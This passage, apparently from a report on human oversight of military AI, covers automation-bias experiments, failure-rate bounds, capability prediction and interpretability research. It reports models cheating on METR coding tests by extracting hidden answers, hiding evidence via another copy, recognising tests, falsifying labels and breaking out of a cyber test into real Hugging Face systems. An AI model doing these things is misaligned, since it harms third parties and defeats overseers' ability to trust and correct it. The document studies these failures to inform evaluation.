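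Aegis is an attractive model, but its contrast with Patriot doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge. Ships and Patriot batteries have different missions, careers and cultures, and CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* presents the contrast as a case of organisational policies and procedures. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, also shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Ding counts this accident, too, among those in which software development was central. A crew also couldn't write the rules of a neural network, only limits on its use, such as where and at what it may fire.

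People can sometimes recognise that a system has failed while knowing little about how it works. In September 1983, a new Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought it absurd that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the false alarm. Scharre tells the story to show the value of human judgment, and in this case Petrov's judgment drew on what he knew about nuclear strategy.

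### Seeing the whole model

Unlike accidents, where everything varies at once, an experiment can vary what people know about a system while keeping the system the same. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports preregistered experiments of this kind with 3,800 participants recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that multiplied each fact about an apartment by a fixed weight and added up the results. The model used two facts for some participants and eight for others. Half could see the weights, and the other half saw a black box that made the same predictions.

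People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were better at predicting its estimates, and in that sense they understood it. But they did not follow them more closely when they were good, and people who saw a model's weights were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. One such mistake was overpricing a small apartment with unusually many bathrooms. The error arises because the model adds a fixed amount for each bathroom, which anyone who could see the weights had enough information to work out.

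The researchers suspected that people who saw the weights had too much to look at. When they drew attention to an apartment's unusual features, the disadvantage of seeing the model largely disappeared. The experiment shows that people may know how a model works and fail to use that knowledge when it matters, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is useless.

There is also a more basic reason why understanding a model may not reveal its errors. A model is wrong about a case $x$ when

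$$\hat f(x)\neq y$$

where $\hat f(x)$ is its output and $y$ the correct answer. Knowing how the model works helps a person predict the left side. It doesn't supply the right side, which takes knowledge of apartments, aircraft or patients. Petrov could not explain the left side but had a good idea of the right. The planner who might have saved the Tornado needed both, the Patriot's criteria and the route that friendly pilots would fly.

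### Explanations that people can check

Users of a real system are more likely to see an explanation of one output, such as highlighted words in a text, than all the system's weights. Bansal, Wu and co-authors tested such explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Online participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered logic questions from law school admission tests. They received advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations led to no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

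Choosing an AI as accurate as its users was a good decision. If the AI is much more accurate than they are, people who accept all its answers will score well, and an explanation that merely persuades them to accept those answers will seem to help.

Vasconcelos and co-authors found a more favourable result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that sometimes chose the wrong one. In easy mazes, explanations made little difference to how often people accepted a wrong answer. In hard mazes, explanations reduced this overreliance if they made the answer easier to check. For example, a line drawn through the maze lets people see whether the route crosses a wall. People were also more willing to check when they stood to gain more from it.

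The researchers explain this as a comparison of costs and benefits. Let $c$ be the effort of checking an answer, $p$ the probability that the AI is wrong, and $b$ the benefit of catching an error. In simplified form, a person has reason to check when

$$pb>c$$

An explanation helps if it lowers $c$. A long list of network features probably raises it, and a Patriot crew with one minute to decide faces a very high $c$ whatever the screen shows. In the maze task, the useful explanation concerned the answer rather than how the AI had found it. The result therefore supports giving people something to verify, but only weakly supports teaching them how a system works.

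Misjudging $p$ matters just as much. If people believe a system almost never fails, checking it seems pointless. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This complicates the behavioral position, because a table that accurately reports a very low error rate may make its reader less likely to notice the next error. The table therefore also has to show where the rare failures occur.

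Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found no clear benefit from explanations. They also found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the best designs get people to engage critically with an output and verify it independently, whereas simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

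### Teaching people where a model fails

In other experiments, people have learned when a model fails. Bansal and co-authors call the line between the cases a model gets right and those it gets wrong its **error boundary**. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), participants worked on a simulated production line, where an AI advised them whether each object was defective. They were not told how the AI worked, and had to learn when to overrule it by seeing whether its advice had been right. They did this better when the errors followed a simple rule, such as a combination of shape and colour, and when the AI always failed in the cases the rule covered, rather than only sometimes.

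This can matter more than accuracy. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $q$ the share of its errors that the user can recognise in advance, and $h$ the user's own accuracy on those cases. If the user never overrules a correct output, the accuracy of the two together is

$$a+(1-a)\,qh$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right 80 per cent of the time and its user recognises nine in ten of its errors. If the user corrects 90 per cent of the errors they recognise ($h=0.9$), the two together are right about 96 per cent of the time. If the model is instead right 90 per cent of the time but fails so unpredictably that the user recognises only one error in ten, the team is right about 91 per cent of the time with the same $h$. In a companion paper of the same year, Bansal and co-authors showed that replacing a model with a more accurate one can make the team worse if the new model fails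 on cases where users have learned to trust the old one. Suppliers of updates therefore need to tell users how the pattern of errors has changed, as well as the average accuracy.

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar and co-authors tried to teach people directly when to rely on a model. Their software searched for groups of cases in which people relied on the model too much or too little, and a language model described each group in plain English. Participants then practised on examples from these groups and received feedback. The training raised their accuracy by about five percentage points in a task where they judged whether a blurred road scene contained a traffic light. Participants who received only recommendations about when to trust the model did not benefit. The training made no clear difference in a second task, where participants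 answered exam questions with a chatbot's help.

The traffic-light result is the best experimental support here for teaching people when a system fails, but it is modest. The software could also find only failures that occurred in its data. If the data contained no fog, a participant who learned that the model misses traffic lights at night would have learned nothing about how it performs in fog.

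In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had graded, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. Some looked for wrongly awarded points by working out the AI's strengths and weaknesses, which they found more satisfying. When asked what would help, participants said they wanted insight into both the AI's capabilities and its decision process. The workshops collected opinions and designs but did not measure whether either kind of insight helped anyone find more errors.

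### Cadets and aircraft silhouettes

Most of these participants were members of the public doing everyday tasks. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested a task closer to military decisions in a survey experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least AI background were somewhat averse to the algorithm, those with a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate what they know.

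Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. Participants identified aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wingtips and tail. They had five practice rounds, then ten timed rounds of 7 or 10 seconds each, in which some features were partly or fully hidden. The adviser, human or AI, had either "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or was still being tested and trained.

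Cadets changed their answers less often than the public. The rates were 14 and 23 per cent in the paper's summary tables but 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in its text, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Using the second set of figures, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds with a well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent with an untested one. The public's rates were nearly the same for both, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets had better calibrated trust and were less prone to automation bias.

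The cadets responded sensibly to what they were told about testing, which is encouraging for anyone who wants officers to use behavioral evidence. But the experiment assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the well-tested adviser was no more reliable than the other, and knowing about the testing could not help the cadets judge the advice. It is still unknown whether they would make good use of a real table of failure rates.

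The comparison with the public is harder to interpret. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who can do a task themselves have less reason to take advice, so the cadets' advantage could come as much from knowing aircraft or trying harder as from knowing about AI. The public sample also answered in 2022, before chatbots became common. Kahn and colleagues give reasons why this shouldn't matter much, but acknowledge that they can't prove the cadets' training caused the difference.

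Neither survey measured how well participants understood the system they were using. "AI knowledge" meant the answers to two general quiz questions, which 14 per cent of the cadets and 0.3 per cent of the original 9,000 answered correctly. A person could get both right without knowing when this adviser failed or how it recognised a wing. The results are relevant to general courses about AI, such as the curriculum in the White House memorandum, but they provide little evidence on whether operators should learn how a system works or what its limitations are.

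### An experiment that could decide

None of these studies taught one group where a system fails and another how it works, then compared them under conditions that neither had seen. Resolving the dispute would require that comparison. Success in familiar conditions would prove little, because supporters of mechanistic understanding mainly claim that it helps in unfamiliar ones.

The existing experiments have other gaps. Participants were mostly laypeople with little at stake. The models were either simple enough to read or simulated, and the explanations of more complex models may not have shown the true computation. If a false explanation misleads people, that doesn't show what effect a true one would have. Many studies also ask people how well they understand a system, which is a poor substitute for counting the errors they catch. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274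 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone while an AI ruled out unsafe actions. Those left with a single action felt less knowledgeable than those with a choice, yet made better decisions.

The vehicle classifier would suit a better experiment. Researchers could train it on images in which every military vehicle has left tracks, and confirm by intervening on the network that it relies on them. They would then know the mechanism, because they had planted it. They could divide trained drone operators at random into four groups and give each the same hours of instruction:

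- general lessons about AI;
- the classifier's failure rates in the tested conditions, with practice on its mistakes;
- its reliance on tracks, with examples but no failure rates;
- the computations that turn an image of tracks into a box.

Everyone would then judge the classifier's boxes, half in tested conditions and half in new ones, such as paved roads or fresh snow. Each person's score would be the share of wrong boxes they dismiss minus the share of correct boxes they dismiss. Someone who dismisses every box would score zero, as would someone who dismisses none. Operators should do the task once with 10 seconds per box and once with several minutes, because the value of knowing a mechanism may depend on having time to think about it.

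The experiment needn't be enormous. To detect a rise from 60 to 70 per cent in the share of wrong boxes dismissed, with the usual 80 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent risk of a false positive, a comparison of two groups needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6\times0.4+0.7\times0.3)}{(0.7-0.6)^2}\approx353$$

independent judgments in each. If every operator judged 20 wrong boxes, and one person's judgments were moderately correlated (0.2), about 85 operators per group would be enough, or 340 in all. That is fewer than the 529 cadets whom the West Point researchers invited.

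If the second group did as well as the third and fourth even on paved roads, operators would not need to learn how the classifier works, and the word "functioning" in the Pentagon's training rule would add little in practice. If the third group did better than the second there, operators should learn the working principle. Only a clear lead for the fourth group would support the strong claim that overseers must understand the computations, and the apartment experiments give some reason to expect the opposite. Teaching a fifth group a plausible but false principle, such as that the classifier relies on outlines, could show how much harm a confident mistake does.

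A second trial should test the weak claim with engineers instead of operators. Each engineer would get the same classifier and ten test flights, but only half would see an analysis of the network's internals. The researchers would count how many serious failures each engineer found before the classifier went into service. Even if the analysis made no difference to a hurried operator, it might help an engineer decide to test the drone over a paved road.

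## How far anyone can know when a frontier model will fail

A frontier model's failures are harder to foresee than the vehicle classifier's because the model has no fixed task. The army might give one to its intelligence staff, who at first use it only to summarise patrol reports. To gain behavioral understanding of it, the first officer would start as she did with the classifier, by testing it and recording its failures.

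### What a clean record proves

In an invented example, the staff compare 3,000 of the model's summaries with the original reports and find no serious mistakes. The failure rate might be zero, but a model that fails on average once in 5,000 summaries would also, more likely than not, pass the same check.

If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

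$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 trials without a serious mistake, the staff can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of such mistakes is below about 0.1 per cent. If they summarise 2,000 reports a day, that could still mean about two serious mistakes a day.

The bound applies only to the same mixture of reports. Say that 30 of the 3,000 were transcripts of radio calls and the rest were typed. For radio transcripts alone, the bound is 3/30, or about 10 per cent. Then fighting starts, patrols stop typing, and half of all reports are radio transcripts. The bound on the overall rate is now about

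$$0.5\times10\%+0.5\times0.1\%\approx5\%$$

which is fifty times higher, although the model is the same and has never failed a test. It may handle radio transcripts perfectly well. The staff simply have little evidence either way, and could get more by testing a few thousand transcripts.

The bound is often too optimistic because it assumes that the trials are independent and that someone notices every failure. If a handful of people wrote all 3,000 reports in much the same style, the record amounts to fewer than 3,000 independent trials. Checkers can also easily miss that a fluent summary leaves out one important sentence. If they catch only a share $s$ of the serious mistakes, the bound rises to $3/(sn)$.

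Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI simulated how the model would behave on 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company. Another model rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4, where 4 means an action is part of a broader misaligned plan. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), no task received a 4. The rate of such actions on similar tasks is therefore below about 1 in 18,000, assuming the rating model would catch them all. This is good evidence, but at a million tasks a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean about 55 such actions daily. OpenAI warns that its staff's tasks differ from its customers' tasks.

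Small tests miss rare failures. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task in which a model might falsify data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 36 of 100. If Apollo had also run Astra only 100 times, the chance of seeing no falsified labels would have been

$$(1-0.0017)^{100}\approx0.84$$

### Too many uses to list

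Staff who have a model that can summarise reports will soon ask it to translate a letter, write a program to sort the reports, or suggest where a missing convoy might be. They can learn little from the 3,000 summaries about how well it will do these things. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task people might give it. Even when a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) covers a task, the real cases may be harder or easier than the test questions.

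Without a full list of contexts, the model's overall failure rate isn't even well defined until someone decides what to use the model for.

People assume that a colleague who can solve differential equations can also add up a column of figures, so they don't test her on it. A 2024 paper in *Nature* by Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues examined whether this inference works for language models. It partly does, since tasks that people found easy were also easier for the models. But even larger models with more training to follow instructions had no range of easy tasks where either the model made no mistakes or people could spot the ones it made.

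Andreas Kaltenbrunner, an outside researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, noted that these models tended to give plausible wrong answers instead of avoiding a question. According to AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Wout Schellaert, one of the paper's authors, concluded that user supervision is not the solution, because people rely on models too much and fail to recognise wrong answers at various levels of difficulty. This is discouraging for overseers who must catch errors.

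Those results come from models that developers have since replaced. The team later collected dozens of examples of the same problems in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These anecdotes show that the problems persisted but not how common they were, and those models are now old too. The 2024 error rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a frontier model will fail in 2026. The warning against inferring success on easy tasks from success on hard ones still seems sensible until someone shows that the inference is safe.

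In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people who see a model get something right or wrong change their expectations about where else it will succeed. They collected about 19,000 examples of these changes across 79 tasks. People generalised in consistent ways that the researchers could predict, but the models' actual successes did not follow the same pattern. As a result, when mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than less capable ones on the cases people chose to use them for.

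In a hypothetical example, a weak model gets 60 of 100 tasks right. Its users trust it with only the 20 simplest, and it makes 1 mistake. A stronger model gets 80 right, which impresses its users, so they trust it with 60 tasks and it makes 9 mistakes. Although the second model is better, the error rate on the tasks users give it has risen from 5 to 15 per cent. A duty to understand a system's limitations is partly a duty to avoid this kind of overreliance.

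### Predicting success from a task's demands

Listing every task may be unnecessary if someone can predict a model's success from what a task demands. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe a method, ADeLe, that attempts this. They wrote 18 scales for the demands a task can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social sciences, and volume of work. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A language model used these scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and the researchers then gave the questions to 15 models.

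A model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If its abilities on four scales are (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task's demands are (0, 4, 1, 0), it will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is too low. For more precise predictions, the researchers trained a small statistical model, an "assessor", to predict from a question's ratings whether a given language model would answer correctly.

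They measured the assessor by its AUC, the same ranking score as in the pneumonia study, on which guessing earns 0.5.

| Questions to predict | Average over 15 models | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The researchers also built a rival assessor by retraining a language model on the text of the questions. It did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.69 on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports about 88 per cent accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The 2025 paper reports AUCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these models on familiar tasks, so Microsoft's figure may be an AUC rather than the share of correct predictions.

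*Nature* published the final version on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). The method matters to the dispute about understanding because it extends behavioral understanding to untested tasks without anyone examining a network's computations. It also explains some results that looked contradictory. The same model can score above 90 per cent on one test of "reasoning" and below 15 per cent on another because the second test demands more.

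An officer still couldn't rely on the assessor when choosing which summaries to check. Its AUC of 0.71 means that it ranks a wrong answer above a right one in nearly three of ten pairs. Its predictions for new benchmarks were worst for the models that reason at length before answering, which are the closest in the study to current frontier models. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of varied and very hard questions, and expect better data to help.

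The assessor is better at estimating how often a model will fail across many questions. On new benchmarks, its predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average. This would be accurate enough to warn the staff that the model will get a third of their translations wrong. But a prediction with an error of that size can't distinguish a model that fails once in a thousand times from one that fails once in thirty.

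The study also tested whether answers were correct, mainly in written tests. It included few tasks in which a model must act and respond to changing circumstances, and its scales do not measure tendencies such as deleting files without permission. The researchers suggest adding scales for these tendencies.

### When a result depends on the scoring

Testers can also disagree about what counts as a failure. METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, tried in June to measure the **time horizon** of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

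Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends enormously on what METR does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
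|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

To see why the choice matters so much, take 20 attempts at a long task, of which 8 succeed honestly, 6 fail and 6 involve cheating. (The numbers are invented.) The success rate is

$$\frac{8}{20}=40\%,\qquad \frac{8}{14}\approx57\%,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{14}{20}=70\%$$

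for the three treatments in the table's order. Under the first, the task lies beyond the model's 50 per cent horizon, and under the others it lies within it. Leaving out the cheating also left METR with no data at all for several of its most informative long tasks.

METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Its estimate for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was much less uncertain. That estimate was 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

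For an army deciding what work to give the model, the standard method makes the most sense, because a program that passes its tests by exploiting them doesn't do the job. But the method can underestimate the model's ability, since a model that takes a shortcut might have succeeded without it. Anthropic handled a smaller version of this problem better. When it discovered that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 11 answers in a web-search test by unintended routes, it blocked the leaks and ran those problems again. The model still got 8 of them right, and its overall score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. Repairing a test this way works if the model doesn't find another loophole.

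METR still judged Sol not to be far beyond other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. An outsider seeking behavioral understanding of Sol would thus have had to rely partly on OpenAI.

### Models that recognise a test

A frontier model might behave differently during a test, because it can sometimes recognise that someone is testing it. Researchers call this recognition **evaluation awareness**. They usually measure it by reading the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, and counting how often the model mentions that it might be in a test.

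Rates of evaluation awareness have risen quickly. In November 2025, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that the rate had increased from 1 or 2 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 per cent in an experimental model. Hobbhahn also said that covert harmful behavior became more common when researchers removed the awareness. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of a test that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 opportunities for blackmail and attempted murder. The model often wrote that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real situations (quoted in Willison 2025). The trials were also not very independent, because they were many variants of only three scenarios.

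When Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage in 2026, the model's chain of thought mentioned a possible test in 41.1 per cent of samples, and in 50.6 per cent when Astra reasoned for longest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was safe. In OpenAI's simulation of ordinary coding work, Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test 9.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original conversations, which came from several models.

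Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share $a$ of the trials. Only the other trials are informative, so the bound for a clean record becomes

$$p\approx\frac{3}{(1-a)\,n}$$

If the model recognises half the trials as tests, the bound only doubles, and testers can offset this by running twice as many. But if it recognises 99 in 100, then 10,000 clean trials count as only 100, and the bound is 3 per cent. The formula also assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise every trial. A staged opportunity for blackmail probably looks more like a test than a request to fix a bug does, as the gap between Apollo's figures and OpenAI's suggests. Models may therefore be most likely to recognise tests for the most harmful failures.

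Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. If the model treats its surroundings as a simulation, it may take risks that it would avoid elsewhere, and the test would then overstate the danger. Models can also mistake real surroundings for simulated ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that, before some earlier security incidents, models from companies other than OpenAI wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated.

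OpenAI examined whether awareness of being tested explained Astra's better behavior. Astra had 53 per cent fewer severe flags than Sol overall, and about 57 per cent fewer on tasks where neither model's chain of thought mentioned a test. Awareness stated in the chain of thought therefore does not account for the improvement, though unstated awareness could still account for some of it. OpenAI found that Astra writes shorter and less informative chains of thought than Sol. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, an analysis of the model's internals suggested a suspicion of testing in about 29 per cent of transcripts, according to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*.

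In June, METR said it was reassuring that Sol's misbehavior was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR added that it might become more worried if later models showed much less misbehavior, since they might have learned to hide it. Astra followed ten weeks later with a much better record and a less informative chain of thought. Real improvement is a plausible explanation, which OpenAI supports with tests it built only after it finished training Astra, but better concealment would also produce a better record.

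### Tests that reached the outside world

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into real systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says the incident centered on very difficult problems from a test called ExploitGym. AISI mentions other cases in which models attacked real public software projects.

The developers can hardly have been surprised that such models could break into systems, since the test was meant to measure that ability. They also knew something about the models' tendencies. METR had reported weeks earlier that Sol cheated and concealed misbehavior, and OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide the evidence. But the developers seem not to have foreseen that these tendencies would lead a model to break out of a test and into someone else's computers.

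After the incident, OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing. It also built a test from some of the hardest ExploitGym problems, with a tempting target planted outside the assigned task. Without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of cases when it reasoned for longest, while Astra never did. (OpenAI's launch announcement gives 48 per cent for Sol on what appears to be the same test.)

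A failure that common is easy to find. Five trials would have revealed it with a probability of

$$1-(1-0.554)^5\approx98\%$$

To foresee this behavior, someone therefore had to think of testing what a model does when it can't solve its task and an unauthorised route is open. That was a bigger obstacle than the number of trials. The people who tested the vehicle classifier faced the same problem with the paved road. However, the 55.4 per cent figure doesn't show how likely the July incident was, because OpenAI deliberately chose the hardest problems.

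OpenAI has also begun to test whether agents contact each other without authorisation, another behavior documented in its report on the incident. In a sample of Sol's attempts at the new test, 43 per cent of the chains of thought included some speculation about other agents and the possibility of contacting them, compared with under 4 per cent for Astra.

Astra had a perfect score on the planted target but not on a similar test. AISI gave it difficult simulated cybersecurity tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent). When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent). Astra often raised the possibility that its surroundings were simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected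 its actions.

Testers of frontier models have to balance safety against realism in a way that testers of the classifier did not. Flying a drone over a few netted trucks harms nobody, but a test of a capable agent can itself do damage. Testers can prevent this by isolating the agent from the real world, but that makes the test easier for the agent to recognise. In some runs, Astra correctly identified inaccuracies in AISI's simulation.

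### Narrow and open-ended uses

According to its defenders, behavioral understanding requires four kinds of knowledge. Whether the intelligence staff can have this knowledge depends on how they use the model.

| What the staff must know | Summaries of typed patrol reports | Any task the staff think of |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model fails | Yes, within limits set by the number of trials | Only for tasks they have sampled |
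| How it fails, and with what harm | Common failures yes, very rare ones no | General tendencies, but not every form they may take |
| Where the tested contexts end | Yes, if they write the limits down | No, because nobody can list the contexts |
| Signs that it has left them | Often, such as a new format or language | Few, because almost any request looks normal |

The first column describes knowledge that a conscientious unit could gather in weeks, provided it uses one fixed version of the model, draws test reports from real work, and has someone who knows the originals look for mistakes. Evaluation awareness is less of a problem here, since the test can use the same reports that the model handles every day. For a narrow use with severe consequences, such as one where a bad summary could lead to an attack on a school, a failure-rate bound of 1 in 1,000 is too weak, and the unit will probably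 never run enough trials to get an acceptable one. It would need a person to check each summary that matters.

The staff can also divide an open-ended use into narrow ones and approve each separately. They could approve typed reports now and radio transcripts after testing more of them, and they may never approve searches for missing convoys. This would satisfy a duty to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, but it gives up much of the appeal of a general-purpose model. It also works badly for agents that choose their own steps, because an agent can take actions that nobody listed even when its assignment is narrow.

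Some results would justify more confidence in open-ended use. Developers could publish the failure rates they expect before each release and compare them with what happens afterwards. OpenAI could check the figure from its simulation this way: 34 severe flags in 54,218 tasks, or 0.063 per cent. If such forecasts held up for several models in a row, among customers as well as staff, users would have reason to trust the next forecast. Methods such as ADeLe would need to predict success on new kinds of task as well as on familiar ones, and to predict when an agent will exceed its instructions as well as when it will get an answer wrong.

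Testers would also need simulations that a model can't tell from real use. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the real record of a coding task from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time. Random guessing would give 50 per cent, so simulations of ordinary coding may already be close to indistinguishable from real use. Testers have few real records to imitate for the rare situations in which a failure would be catastrophic, so they may need evidence from inside the model that it didn't recognise the test.

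## How far anyone can know how a frontier model computes

Developers can look for this evidence because they can record and change every number inside their own models. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic followed parts of a commercial model's computation from question to answer, but only for some outputs. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the company's summary of the research, says that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

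### Finding features

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention moves information between tokens, and artificial neurons process the information at each token.

Reading the neurons one by one doesn't get researchers far, since a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. The likely reason is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get around this by training a second network to imitate the neurons. The second network consists of a very large number of features, and its training keeps most of them inactive at any moment. Roughly, the training minimises

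$$\sum_{\ell}\|\hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\|^2+\lambda S$$

Here $y^{\ell}$ is what the model's neurons produce in layer $\ell$, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the imitation. $S$ grows with the number and strength of active features, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalises them. Only about a hundred features are active at each token, so researchers can read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and label it, for example as "Texas". The researchers used up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

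Replacing a model's neurons with features gives only a rough imitation of the model. When Ameisen and colleagues did this with a small research model, their best version chose the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases, which excluded easy ones where the original was very confident.

### Linking features and testing the links

To explain one output, researchers fix the prompt and add back whatever the imitation got wrong on it. They also copy the original model's attention instead of explaining it. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original's output for that prompt. The influence of one feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is

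$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the first feature is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. These influences form an **attribution graph**, a map of the steps from the prompt to the output.

A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Software removes the least important parts, which typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to a tenth. The smaller graph loses about 20 per cent of the behavior the full graph explains. It can still have tens of thousands of connections, so researchers sort related features into groups by hand.

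The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because the copy might reach the same output by a different route. Researchers test it by intervening on the original. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, it answered "Sacramento".

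This is good evidence that the model went through an intermediate step. But the account is incomplete, because the graph also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", and the method can't explain why attention moved information from one token to another.

### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 correctly. In the graph for this sum, one group of features estimated the size of the result, ending in a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another group worked out the last digit exactly from the final digits 6 and 9, ending in a feature for sums that end in 5, and the two groups together gave 95.

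When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the researchers found no sign of it in the graph. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating descriptions in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

The difference could matter to someone who wants to foresee mistakes. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model picks the number nearest to its rough estimate that has the right last digit. With an estimate of 92, it picks 95, which is closer than 85. If the estimate slipped to 89, it would pick 85. The same could happen in a sum with nothing to carry, such as 32 + 41, where an estimate of 67 would lead to 63 instead of 73. A person who believed the model's own description would not think to test sums without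 a carry. The graph can't show whether the model actually makes these mistakes, so finding out would require testing.

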